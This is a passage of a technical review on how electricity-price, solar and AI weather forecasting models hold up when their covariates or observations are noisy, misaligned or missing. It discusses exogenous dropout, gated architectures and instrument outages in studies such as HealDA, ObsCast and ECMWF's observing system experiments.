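Covariates often come from other organisations. European grid operators publish day-ahead forecasts of load, wind and solar power, and Kazmi and Tao, in *How good are TSO load and renewable generation forecasts*, note that power companies feed these into their own models. A model learns from its training data how much to rely on each covariate. If a covariate later becomes wrong, late or absent, the model still relies on it as much as before, which can make its forecasts less accurate.

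Canaydin, Mascarenhas and Kazmi found in *Transparency++* that 0.55% of Germany's solar forecasts and 0.27% of its onshore wind forecasts for 2024 were missing from the grid operators' shared data platform. Gaps are probably more common in live data, because operators often fill them in later. Bundesnetzagentur's *SMARD data gaps* (2026) describes one such case, in which technical problems at the platform's operator left the German regulator's website without correct wholesale prices for several days.

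### A forecaster without covariates as the reference

*Exogenous Dropout* (Hu and Ai, 2026) tests what happens when covariates fail. Its main data come from *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) and cover five markets: the Nordic countries, Belgium, France, Germany and part of the American PJM market. Each market has six years of hourly prices and two covariates, both day-ahead forecasts of load or generation. The models read one week of data and forecast the next 24 hours.

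In the Rapel dataset, the models forecast the water level of a Chilean reservoir 24 days ahead from rainfall and inflow. In the Weather dataset, they forecast one channel from a German weather station four hours ahead, with 20 other channels as covariates. For both, Hu and Ai gave the models the actual future values of the covariates. No operator can forecast these values perfectly, so the clean results on these two datasets overstate how much covariates help.

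The researchers left the history of the target intact and damaged all the covariates at once, in both the past and the future part:

- Noise has the same standard deviation as the covariate, so half of the variance in the damaged input is noise.
- Misalignment shifts the covariates by 3 to 24 time steps.
- Missing covariates become zero, the training average, with no mark to show that they are missing.

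They compared every result with a floor, the MSE of a PatchTST model that never uses covariates:

$$\text{degradation against the floor} = \frac{\text{MSE} - \text{MSE}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{floor}}}$$

A positive value means that the model does worse than a forecaster with no covariates, so the operator would do better to switch to that forecaster until the fault ends.

The degradation ratio is not enough to answer this question, because it compares a model only with itself. On the price data, noise multiplies the error by about 1.40 for both iTransformer and a version of DAG, a network that models how covariates relate to the target. But iTransformer's error ends up 62% above the floor, and DAG's only 3% above it. An operator who can't detect the noise loses little by keeping DAG, but iTransformer would be a bad choice.

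### Hiding covariates during training

The version of DAG in that comparison was trained with exogenous dropout. At each training step, this method sets each covariate to zero with probability $p$, over its whole past and future, and multiplies the remaining covariates by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average input the same. Hu and Ai used $p = 0.3$ in the main tests. After training, the model receives every covariate unchanged. Hu and Ai describe the earlier random masking in *FTimeXer* (2026) as closely related.

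With two covariates, training hides at least one in 51% of steps and both in 9%. The missing-covariate test on the price data therefore repeats a situation from training. Noise and misalignment are a stronger test because training includes neither.

A linear model shows why hiding inputs could also help against noise. Let $c_k$ be the amount that covariate $k$ adds to the forecast. Dropout multiplies $c_k$ by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$, so the average training error is

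$$\text{clean MSE} + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k \overline{c_k^2}$$

where the bar means an average over the training data. If each covariate supplies one standardised value with weight $w_k$, the extra term is $0.43\sum_k w_k^2$ for $p = 0.3$. Training with added noise of variance 0.43 would impose the same penalty on large, cancelling weights. PJM's two covariates, load forecasts for the whole system and for one zone within it, are the kind of similar inputs that allow such weights.

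### Results on the price data

The table gives the percentage degradation relative to the floor, averaged over the five markets. In each cell, the first number is without dropout and the second is with dropout.

| Model | Clean | Noise | Misaligned | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | −27.5 → −26.1 | 32.2 → 3.4 | 24.8 → −7.9 | 23.7 → −4.3 |
| BoundEx | −16.5 → −11.9 | 28.9 → 11.3 | 1.3 → −1.4 | 28.3 → 3.6 |
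| TimeXer | −17.9 → −17.3 | 34.3 → 25.1 | 19.0 → 7.1 | 27.5 → 13.2 |
| iTransformer | 15.5 → 9.9 | 61.9 → 31.4 | 60.8 → 30.5 | 51.9 → 35.2 |
| CrossLinear | 15.5 → 16.8 | 62.3 → 32.3 | 48.5 → 24.2 | 50.7 → 29.1 |

Dropout helped every model under every fault. It improved DAG about as much under noise as with missing covariates, whereas in SensorFault-Bench, training methods seemed to help mainly against faults like those used in training.

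DAG lost little accuracy on clean data, with its MSE rising from 0.255 to 0.259. Hu and Ai call the loss negligible in general, but BoundEx's error on clean data rose by about 5%.

Even with dropout, most models have higher error than PatchTST when the covariates are missing. TimeXer's error is 13% higher, so an operator who noticed the outage could do better by switching to PatchTST. DAG with dropout has lower error than PatchTST in the same situation, so there would be no reason to switch.

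This floor also partly measures whether DAG is a better model than PatchTST, which is a weakness. When every covariate is zero, DAG has only the price history, as PatchTST does, yet its error is 4.3% lower. On Rapel and Weather, DAG beats the floor by 8.4% and 14.5% with all covariates missing, even without dropout. Retraining each model without covariates would give a stricter reference, but Hu and Ai don't report this.

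DAG's own result with missing covariates is a rough substitute. On the price data, its error is higher with noisy covariates than with missing ones (3.4% against −4.3%), so an operator who detects the noise should set the covariates to zero. Misaligned covariates are still worth keeping, because they give −7.9%.

In *SLiDE*, Pütz, Glavas and colleagues (2026) found that errors rose much less in the same markets when each model was retrained on the noisy covariates. They added noise of half a standard deviation to the covariates' future values. TimeXer's average MSE rose by 3%, from 0.235 to 0.241, whereas Hu and Ai's noise raised it by about 64% without dropout. Retraining explains only part of the difference, because the noise in *SLiDE* was also milder and left past values unchanged. A model can learn to discount a covariate that is always poor, so the greater danger is probably one that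 suddenly gets worse. Pütz and colleagues also point out that the load and generation forecasts already contain ordinary forecast errors, so even the "clean" price results include them.

### Results on the reservoir and weather data

The benefit is less consistent outside the price data. Across five models, three faults and two datasets, dropout made the result worse in 6 of 30 comparisons. Under misalignment on Weather, for example, DAG went from 19.3% below the floor to 12.8% below it. Among the three models that trained reliably (DAG, TimeXer and BoundEx), BoundEx gained the most, going from 38.8% above the floor to 3.5% below it on Weather with missing covariates. With 20 covariates, training almost never hides all of them at once, so this gain does not come only from training on the test condition.

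iTransformer and CrossLinear had larger gains on Weather under noise and with missing covariates, but their results deserve less weight. Training there failed in two of five runs for iTransformer and three of five for CrossLinear, and the averages include the failed runs. CrossLinear also failed in two of five runs in both Belgium and France.

### Limits built into the model

Hu and Ai built BoundEx to test whether a model needs a built-in limit on the influence of covariates. BoundEx first computes a representation $h$ from the target's history alone, then uses the covariates to rescale and shift it:

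$$h_{\text{out}} = (1-g)\,h + g\,(\gamma \circ h + \beta)$$

The covariates determine the scale $\gamma$, the shift $\beta$ and the gate $g$, which lies between 0 and 1. When $g$ is 0, the forecast depends only on history. The gate was meant to close when the covariates were bad.

The gate did not close. On the price data, its average value with dropout was 0.73 for clean covariates, 0.66 for noisy ones and 0.60 when they were all missing. It stayed at 0.73 under misalignment, which is unsurprising because the gate depends only on the covariates. A load forecast shifted by several hours still looks like a normal load forecast, and only a comparison with the price history could reveal the error. The gate also limits the covariates' effect only proportionally. Since $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have no maximum, a partly open gate can still let through a large error.

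Hu and Ai removed the $(1-g)\,h$ fallback, dropout or both to test the effect of each protection separately. The table shows the percentage degradation relative to the floor under noise.

| BoundEx version | Prices | Rapel | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81.2 | 165.7 | 68.7 |
| Dropout only | 25.8 | 116.0 | 38.4 |
| Fallback only | 28.9 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Both | 11.3 | 3.0 | −0.8 |

On the price data, removing dropout from the full BoundEx model raises its degradation from 11% to 29%, about the same as DAG without dropout, even though BoundEx still has its fallback. DAG has no built-in limit, but adding dropout reduces its degradation to 3%. This makes it more robust than BoundEx, so a built-in limit isn't necessary for robustness.

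Limits may still be useful. On Rapel, the fallback provides nearly all of BoundEx's protection, but removing it also ruins the clean forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect. DAG also beat BoundEx under noise on Rapel and Weather before either had dropout, so its lead on those datasets comes mainly from the model rather than from dropout. Hu and Ai did not test a version of DAG with a limit, so their results don't show whether the two protections work better together than alone.

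### Choosing a dropout rate

The best dropout rate depends on how often the covariates fail. On the price data, a rate of 0.3 raises DAG's error by 1.4 percentage points when the data are clean and lowers it by about 28 when the covariates are missing. It therefore lowers the average error only if the covariates are missing more than about 5% of the time, and the German forecasts were missing far less often than that in Canaydin and colleagues' count. A rate of 0.1 does not measurably worsen the clean result and still cuts degradation with missing covariates from 23.7% to 8.6%, so it looks like the better choice for a feed that rarely fails. Higher rates suit an operator who cares most about performance during outages. At 0.7, DAG stays 6.2% below the floor even under noise, but its clean result worsens to −21.9%.

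When software can tell which covariates are missing, another option is to keep a separate model for each combination of available inputs. In *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) treat this as the ideal that other methods should approach, but consider it impractical because each added input doubles the number of combinations. Their wind power forecaster has 24 inputs that can go missing, so it would need almost 17 million models. A price forecaster with two covariates needs only four, which would be a good comparison for dropout during declared outages but don't protect against silent noise or misalignment.

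### Solar forecasts without weather forecasts

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting*, tested solar forecasts with some or all of the future weather forecasts withheld. They trained models on 340 solar stations in Ningbo, China, and tested them on 139 others without further training. The models share one design and differ in what the training hides:

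- Forecast-aligned reconstruction (FA) hides future solar output and future weather observations, as in real use, and trains the model to predict the output.
- Generic reconstruction (GR) hides random patches of any variable except the time of day and year, and trains the model to fill them in.
- Mixed reconstruction (MR) hides what FA hides plus random patches of the other variables, including the weather forecasts.

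The table compares MR and GR by root mean squared error, as a percentage of each station's capacity. "None" means the model received no weather forecast.

| Horizon | MR, full forecast | MR, none | MR ratio | GR, full forecast | GR, none | GR ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12.9 | 16.9 | 1.31 | 14.0 | 18.1 | 1.29 |
| 1 day | 13.5 | 18.6 | 1.38 | 15.0 | 19.4 | 1.29 |
| 3 days | 14.7 | 21.0 | 1.43 | 16.5 | 21.4 | 1.30 |
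| 7 days | 16.8 | 21.9 | 1.30 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 1.21 |

Up to three days ahead, MR has a lower error than GR both with and without weather forecasts, so it is the better choice for an operator at these horizons, however often the forecasts fail. A ranking by relative loss would put GR first because GR has the lower ratio at every horizon.

At seven days, GR is ahead of MR by 0.1 points without a weather forecast and behind by 1.2 with one. If these figures are converted to squared errors and averaged, GR would be the better choice only if weather forecasts were missing more than about 90% of the time. In MAE, GR has no lead even without a weather forecast, and MR is ahead by 17.4 to 17.5.

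The ratio is misleading here only partly because its denominator is small. At three days, MR also loses more in absolute terms, 6.3 points against GR's 4.9, because it had gained more from the weather forecasts. A model that ignored weather forecasts would have a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0, however bad its predictions. To choose a model, a reader needs its error in each condition and an estimate of how often each condition occurs.

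GR probably forecasts less well because its training sometimes leaves future solar output or weather observations visible. These are never available in real use, so GR is trained partly on an easier task. FA is trained on the right task but always with complete weather forecasts, and its error at six hours rises from 13.7 to 18.7 without them. MR does better than FA in every condition, so hiding extra inputs during training did not reduce accuracy here when inputs were complete. When Chen and colleagues withheld only 30% of the weather forecast, MR's error rose by 0.2 points at every horizon, though MR had been trained with inputs hidden at the same rate.

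Chen and colleagues report no model trained without weather forecasts, so their study lacks a proper baseline for MR when those forecasts are missing. Without them, MR has an error of 16.9 at six hours, well below the 25.7 of the better of the study's two persistence forecasts, which reuse past output. But persistence is easy to beat, and a model trained only to work without weather forecasts might do better than MR.

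Withholding the whole forecast is also more severe than the most likely failure. If today's weather forecast doesn't arrive, the operator still has yesterday's, which covers most of the same week with somewhat larger errors. The tests don't include an outdated forecast, so they don't measure how much a single missed update would reduce accuracy.

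## AI weather forecasts with noisy or missing observations

The weather forecasts that solar and price models use as covariates also depend on observations, which are lost when satellite instruments break or weather stations stop reporting. AI models now produce some of these forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run such a model operationally since February 2025. Researchers have tested AI weather models by adding noise to a forecast's initial state and by removing some of the observations used to estimate that state.

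### How observations become a starting state

A weather model needs temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid, but instruments measure only some places at some times. Data assimilation fills in the rest. Every six hours or so, a conventional system combines millions of observations with a short forecast from the previous starting state, called the background. The result, called the analysis, is the starting state for the next forecast.

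For a single temperature, suppose the background is $x_b$ with error variance $\sigma_b^2$, and a thermometer reads $y$ with error variance $\sigma_o^2$. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the best combination is

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - x_b), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

With a background of 18 °C, a reading of 20 °C and equal variances, $K$ is ½ and the analysis is 19 °C. If the thermometer drops out, the analysis is the background, 18 °C. This value still contains information from the thermometer's earlier readings, because they influenced the analysis from which the background forecast started. The benefit fades as forecast errors grow, and Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, estimate that these errors roughly double each day. Part of any false reading from a silent fault also passes into the next background.

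### Noise in the starting state for Hurricane Florence

In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNetv2, an NVIDIA model that forecasts 73 weather variables in six-hour steps. They added noise to a finished analysis, the state for 13 September 2018 in ERA5 (ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather), and forecast the next 84 hours from it.

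Independent Gaussian noise was added to every variable at every grid point, with a standard deviation between 2% and 50% of that variable's standard deviation. Each noise level was tested in 30 runs. The storm's centre was taken as the point of lowest sea-level pressure, and its average distance from the true centre was measured.

The predicted track was about as accurate with up to 10% noise as with none. Track error grew at noise levels of 20% and above, but even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction. Intensity was wrong at every noise level, including zero. The model forecast too high a pressure near the eye, so the predicted storm was too weak and died out too soon. A degradation ratio for intensity could therefore be close to 1 simply because the forecast without noise was already poor.

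Independent noise is also a mild test because it largely averages out over a hurricane, which covers many grid points. Averaging 100 neighbouring points reduces the noise's standard deviation tenfold, so 50% noise becomes 5%. Real analysis errors extend over large areas and do not average out this way. In HealDA, an AI assimilation system, the errors are most evident at large scales, including around 1,000 km, where forecast errors grow most.

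When the noise had a non-zero mean, the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. Lizerbram and colleagues suspect that the shifted inputs no longer matched the averages the model uses for standardisation. However, they set the shift as a percentage of each variable's average, so even the smallest shift, 2%, is nearly 6 °C for a surface temperature averaging 288 K and about 20 hPa for sea-level pressure. The test therefore doesn't show whether a bias of realistic size would do similar harm. It also covers only one storm and one model.

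### Smooth forecasts from random inputs

The researchers also started FourCastNetv2 from random numbers, scaled to the usual range of each variable. Within 84 hours, the model turned them into smooth, coherent maps of sea-level pressure. Most other variables also became smooth, but surface pressure kept much of its randomness, and some relative humidity values stayed below zero.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports a similar result for Aurora, a Microsoft model. About 50 steps after starting from large random patterns, or even a picture of a cat, Aurora produced realistic weather that followed the seasons. This happened only when the model's fixed inputs, such as terrain, were genuine; with random ones, the output stayed noisy.

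These forecasts look like weather but are failures because they contain no information about the current state of the atmosphere. They would mostly pass checks for smoothness or plausible values, and average error can also miss the problem. For all four kinds of random start, the errors in sea-level pressure narrowed towards zero during the forecast, since a typical pressure map is seldom very far from the real one.

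A separate check must therefore test whether the forecast depends on today's weather. In a test with known outcomes, researchers can use the anomaly correlation, which compares the forecast's departures from the seasonal average with the real departures. A forecast started from random numbers should score near zero, however realistic it looks. In daily use, an operator could compare the first six hours of a forecast with new observations that the analysis did not use, and stop the forecast if the two disagree far more than usual.

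Lizerbram and colleagues suggest limiting humidity to between 0% and 100%. This would make the output more physically realistic but would remove one of the few visible signs that the input was meaningless. A system that corrects such values should at least record how many it corrected.

### HealDA and recorded instrument outages

HealDA replaces the conventional assimilation system with a neural network. It uses 24 hours of observations, about 10 million values, to estimate the state of the global atmosphere. Other AI models can start their forecasts from this estimate. Its satellite data come mainly from microwave sounders, which measure temperature and humidity at different heights. Gupta and colleagues trained HealDA to reproduce ERA5 data from 2000 to 2021 and tested it on 2022.

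For each grid cell, satellite and measurement channel, HealDA averages the features of the available observations. Where there are none, it inserts zeros and marks them in an observability mask, much as Chronos-2 does, so a missing sounder is flagged in the input. But HealDA does not take a background forecast as input, so once a sounder has sent no data for 24 hours, the input contains no information from it.

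The 2022 data contain sporadic gaps and month-long losses of microwave sounders, during which analysis error rose by roughly 5% to 10% for most variables. Some large spikes in error coincided with long outages of two types of sounder, MHS and ATMS, including one in May 2022. The spikes affected the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern, and especially humidity about three kilometres up.

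Gupta and colleagues don't report the size of the spikes or separate errors for short and long gaps. Long gaps should do more harm, because a six-hour gap still leaves up to 18 hours of readings from the same instrument in the window.

They describe HealDA as "reasonably robust" to both kinds of loss. This is fair for most variables, because starting with 5% to 10% more error shortens the forecast range by about two to three hours if errors double each day. The description fits humidity and the 500 hPa height less well. Even before any loss, HealDA's error in the 500 hPa height is about twice that of ECMWF's conventional analysis when both are compared with ERA5, so a 10% rise for HealDA is as large in absolute terms as a 20% rise for the conventional analysis.

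Gupta and colleagues later discovered that some of HealDA's temperature and humidity inputs came from a conventional system's background forecast rather than from measurements. The forecast values had been interpolated to the places where satellites had taken readings. The version of HealDA in the outage comparison used these inputs, which may have given it some of the earlier information it was supposed to do without.

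### Recorded and simulated outages

Recorded outages are more realistic than random masking because whole instruments disappear for weeks, and several can disappear together. Windmann and colleagues likewise recommend following simulated tests with tests on faults from a plant's own records. However, a recorded outage leaves no complete observations from the same weeks for comparison, so differences in the weather may explain part of the rise in error.

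A recorded gap also doesn't necessarily mean that an instrument failed. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the month-long gaps arose when someone processed the data for publication. If so, ECMWF's system probably had the readings that HealDA lacked, so comparing the two analyses during those weeks would not show how much a background forecast helps in an outage.

A simulated removal in the same study allows a cleaner comparison, because the dates and all other observations stayed the same. Removing satellite-derived winds and the temperature and humidity inputs described above raised the error in 500 hPa height from 46.6 to 51.6 m²/s². Training the model further without these inputs brought the error down to 49.3. Nearly half of the increase therefore came from the model not being used to working without them.

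A background forecast might help with long outages, but the evidence is indirect. An early version of HealDA with a background had only about 10% less analysis error, and Gupta and colleagues dropped the background as not worth the complexity. They don't report testing it during outages, when it should matter most. The AI system in *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) carries a six-hour forecast into each new analysis. Starting from an empty atmosphere, it needs more than ten cycles to settle, which suggests that observations from over two days earlier still contribute.

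### Weather stations withheld at random

ObsCast, a Microsoft system, forecasts surface weather up to 18 hours ahead for the United States or Europe. It combines weather station reports with radar, satellite and balloon observations. Zhao, Xiang and colleagues trained it without any data from conventional weather models (*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, 2026).

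To simulate outages, the researchers withheld 30% or 50% of the stations at random and left every other input intact. They measured the root mean squared error of temperature, dew point, humidity and wind speed, and show it only in a graph:

| Stations withheld | Error from 1 to 18 hours ahead |
|---|---|
| 30% | nearly indistinguishable from the error with all stations |
| 50% | modestly higher |

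The way ObsCast represents missing stations probably helps. It puts each station on a fine grid and fills empty cells with zero, so a missing station becomes another empty cell. The US grid has about 655,000 cells and at most 23,000 temperature stations, so over 96% of the cells are empty even when every station works. In the traffic and plasma tests, by contrast, zeros replaced readings that the models normally received.

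Zhao and colleagues conclude that ObsCast combines redundant information from many sources. The small loss fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the model makes little use of stations. Withholding all stations would help distinguish these explanations.

Removing stations at random also leaves most places with working stations nearby, as in the road traffic tests. Losing half of them this way increases the typical distance to the nearest working station by only about 41%, and the chance of losing all five stations nearest to a given place is about 3%. A regional power cut, perhaps during the storm that people most need to forecast, could remove those five and every other station for hundreds of kilometres.

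Simultaneous failures could be worse. ObsCast gets its station data through a service that combines hundreds of networks, so one fault there could cut off data from all of them. A failure that also affected radar or satellite data would remove the sources that might compensate. The test covers neither case. It also excludes rain, which far fewer stations measure.

The researchers also write that even with half the stations missing, the loss of accuracy is much smaller than ObsCast's lead over HRRR, the US government's high-resolution forecast. They measured this against ObsCast's own analysis. HRRR is slightly better when temperature forecasts beyond 14 hours are compared with actual station readings, even if ObsCast has every station, so the researchers' claim does not hold for those forecasts.

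### Removing a whole observing system

Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues at ECMWF tested much larger losses of observations in *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026). ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, still starts from analyses that its conventional forecasting system, IFS, produces, so both models could forecast from the same degraded starting states.

The researchers produced new analyses for six months, each time leaving out one class of observations:

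- all conventional data, such as readings from weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft
- all microwave measurements from satellites
- all infrared measurements from satellites
- all radio occultation data, which satellites obtain from the bending of navigation signals in the atmosphere

The most harmful loss was conventional data in the Northern Hemisphere and microwave data in the Southern Hemisphere. Each shortened AIFS's forecast range by about six hours at day five. With complete data, AIFS was ahead of IFS by about half a day in the north and a day in the south, so it remained the better model despite either loss.

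AIFS tended to lose more accuracy than IFS, except when the missing data were radio occultation. For five-day forecasts of high-altitude winds in the tropics, its percentage loss was at least twice as large. Measuring the loss as a percentage explains only part of this gap. With no data missing, AIFS's error is mostly 10% to 25% lower than IFS's, so the same added error would give a percentage loss up to a third larger.

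Bormann and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that AIFS adds less error of its own during the forecast, so errors in the starting state matter more. The second is that the damaged analyses differ systematically from the ones AIFS was trained on. Without conventional data, for example, average sea-level pressure in the analyses was up to 2 hPa lower at high latitudes. Retraining AIFS on such analyses would show how much this difference contributes.

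An ordinary software upgrade provides evidence for the second explanation. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) started several AI models from the analyses of a new version of IFS. The upgrade improved IFS's forecasts but made those of GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS worse, and left Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet about the same. The three models that got worse were the ones fine-tuned after their main training, which made them more sensitive to the exact analysis. An AI model can therefore lose accuracy because its input has changed, even if the new input is better.

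Models that skip conventional data assimilation may be much more fragile. AI-DOP, another ECMWF project, learns to forecast directly from observations. When researchers withheld some types of observation from a very early version, its losses were up to two orders of magnitude larger than those of IFS. Training with missing observations might reduce these losses, but ECMWF has not yet shown that AI-DOP can be as robust as AIFS.

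Missing observations should also make a forecast less certain. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, tested this with Aardvark, a model that forecasts from raw observations. They produced 49 forecasts from each set of observations and split the variance between them into variance from processing the observations and variance from the forecast model. When they withheld IASI, Aardvark's most influential satellite instrument, the variance from processing the observations was 66% to 84% higher over the first four days of the forecast. Total variance changed by only −3% to +4%, because processing the observations accounted for 13% of it at day one and 4% by day ten.

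Total variance determines the width of a forecast interval, and a 4% rise in variance widens the interval by only 2%. If losing IASI raises Aardvark's error by more than 2%, its forecasts will be overconfident during an outage. The experiment measured the spread of the forecasts without IASI but not their error, so it doesn't show whether this happens.
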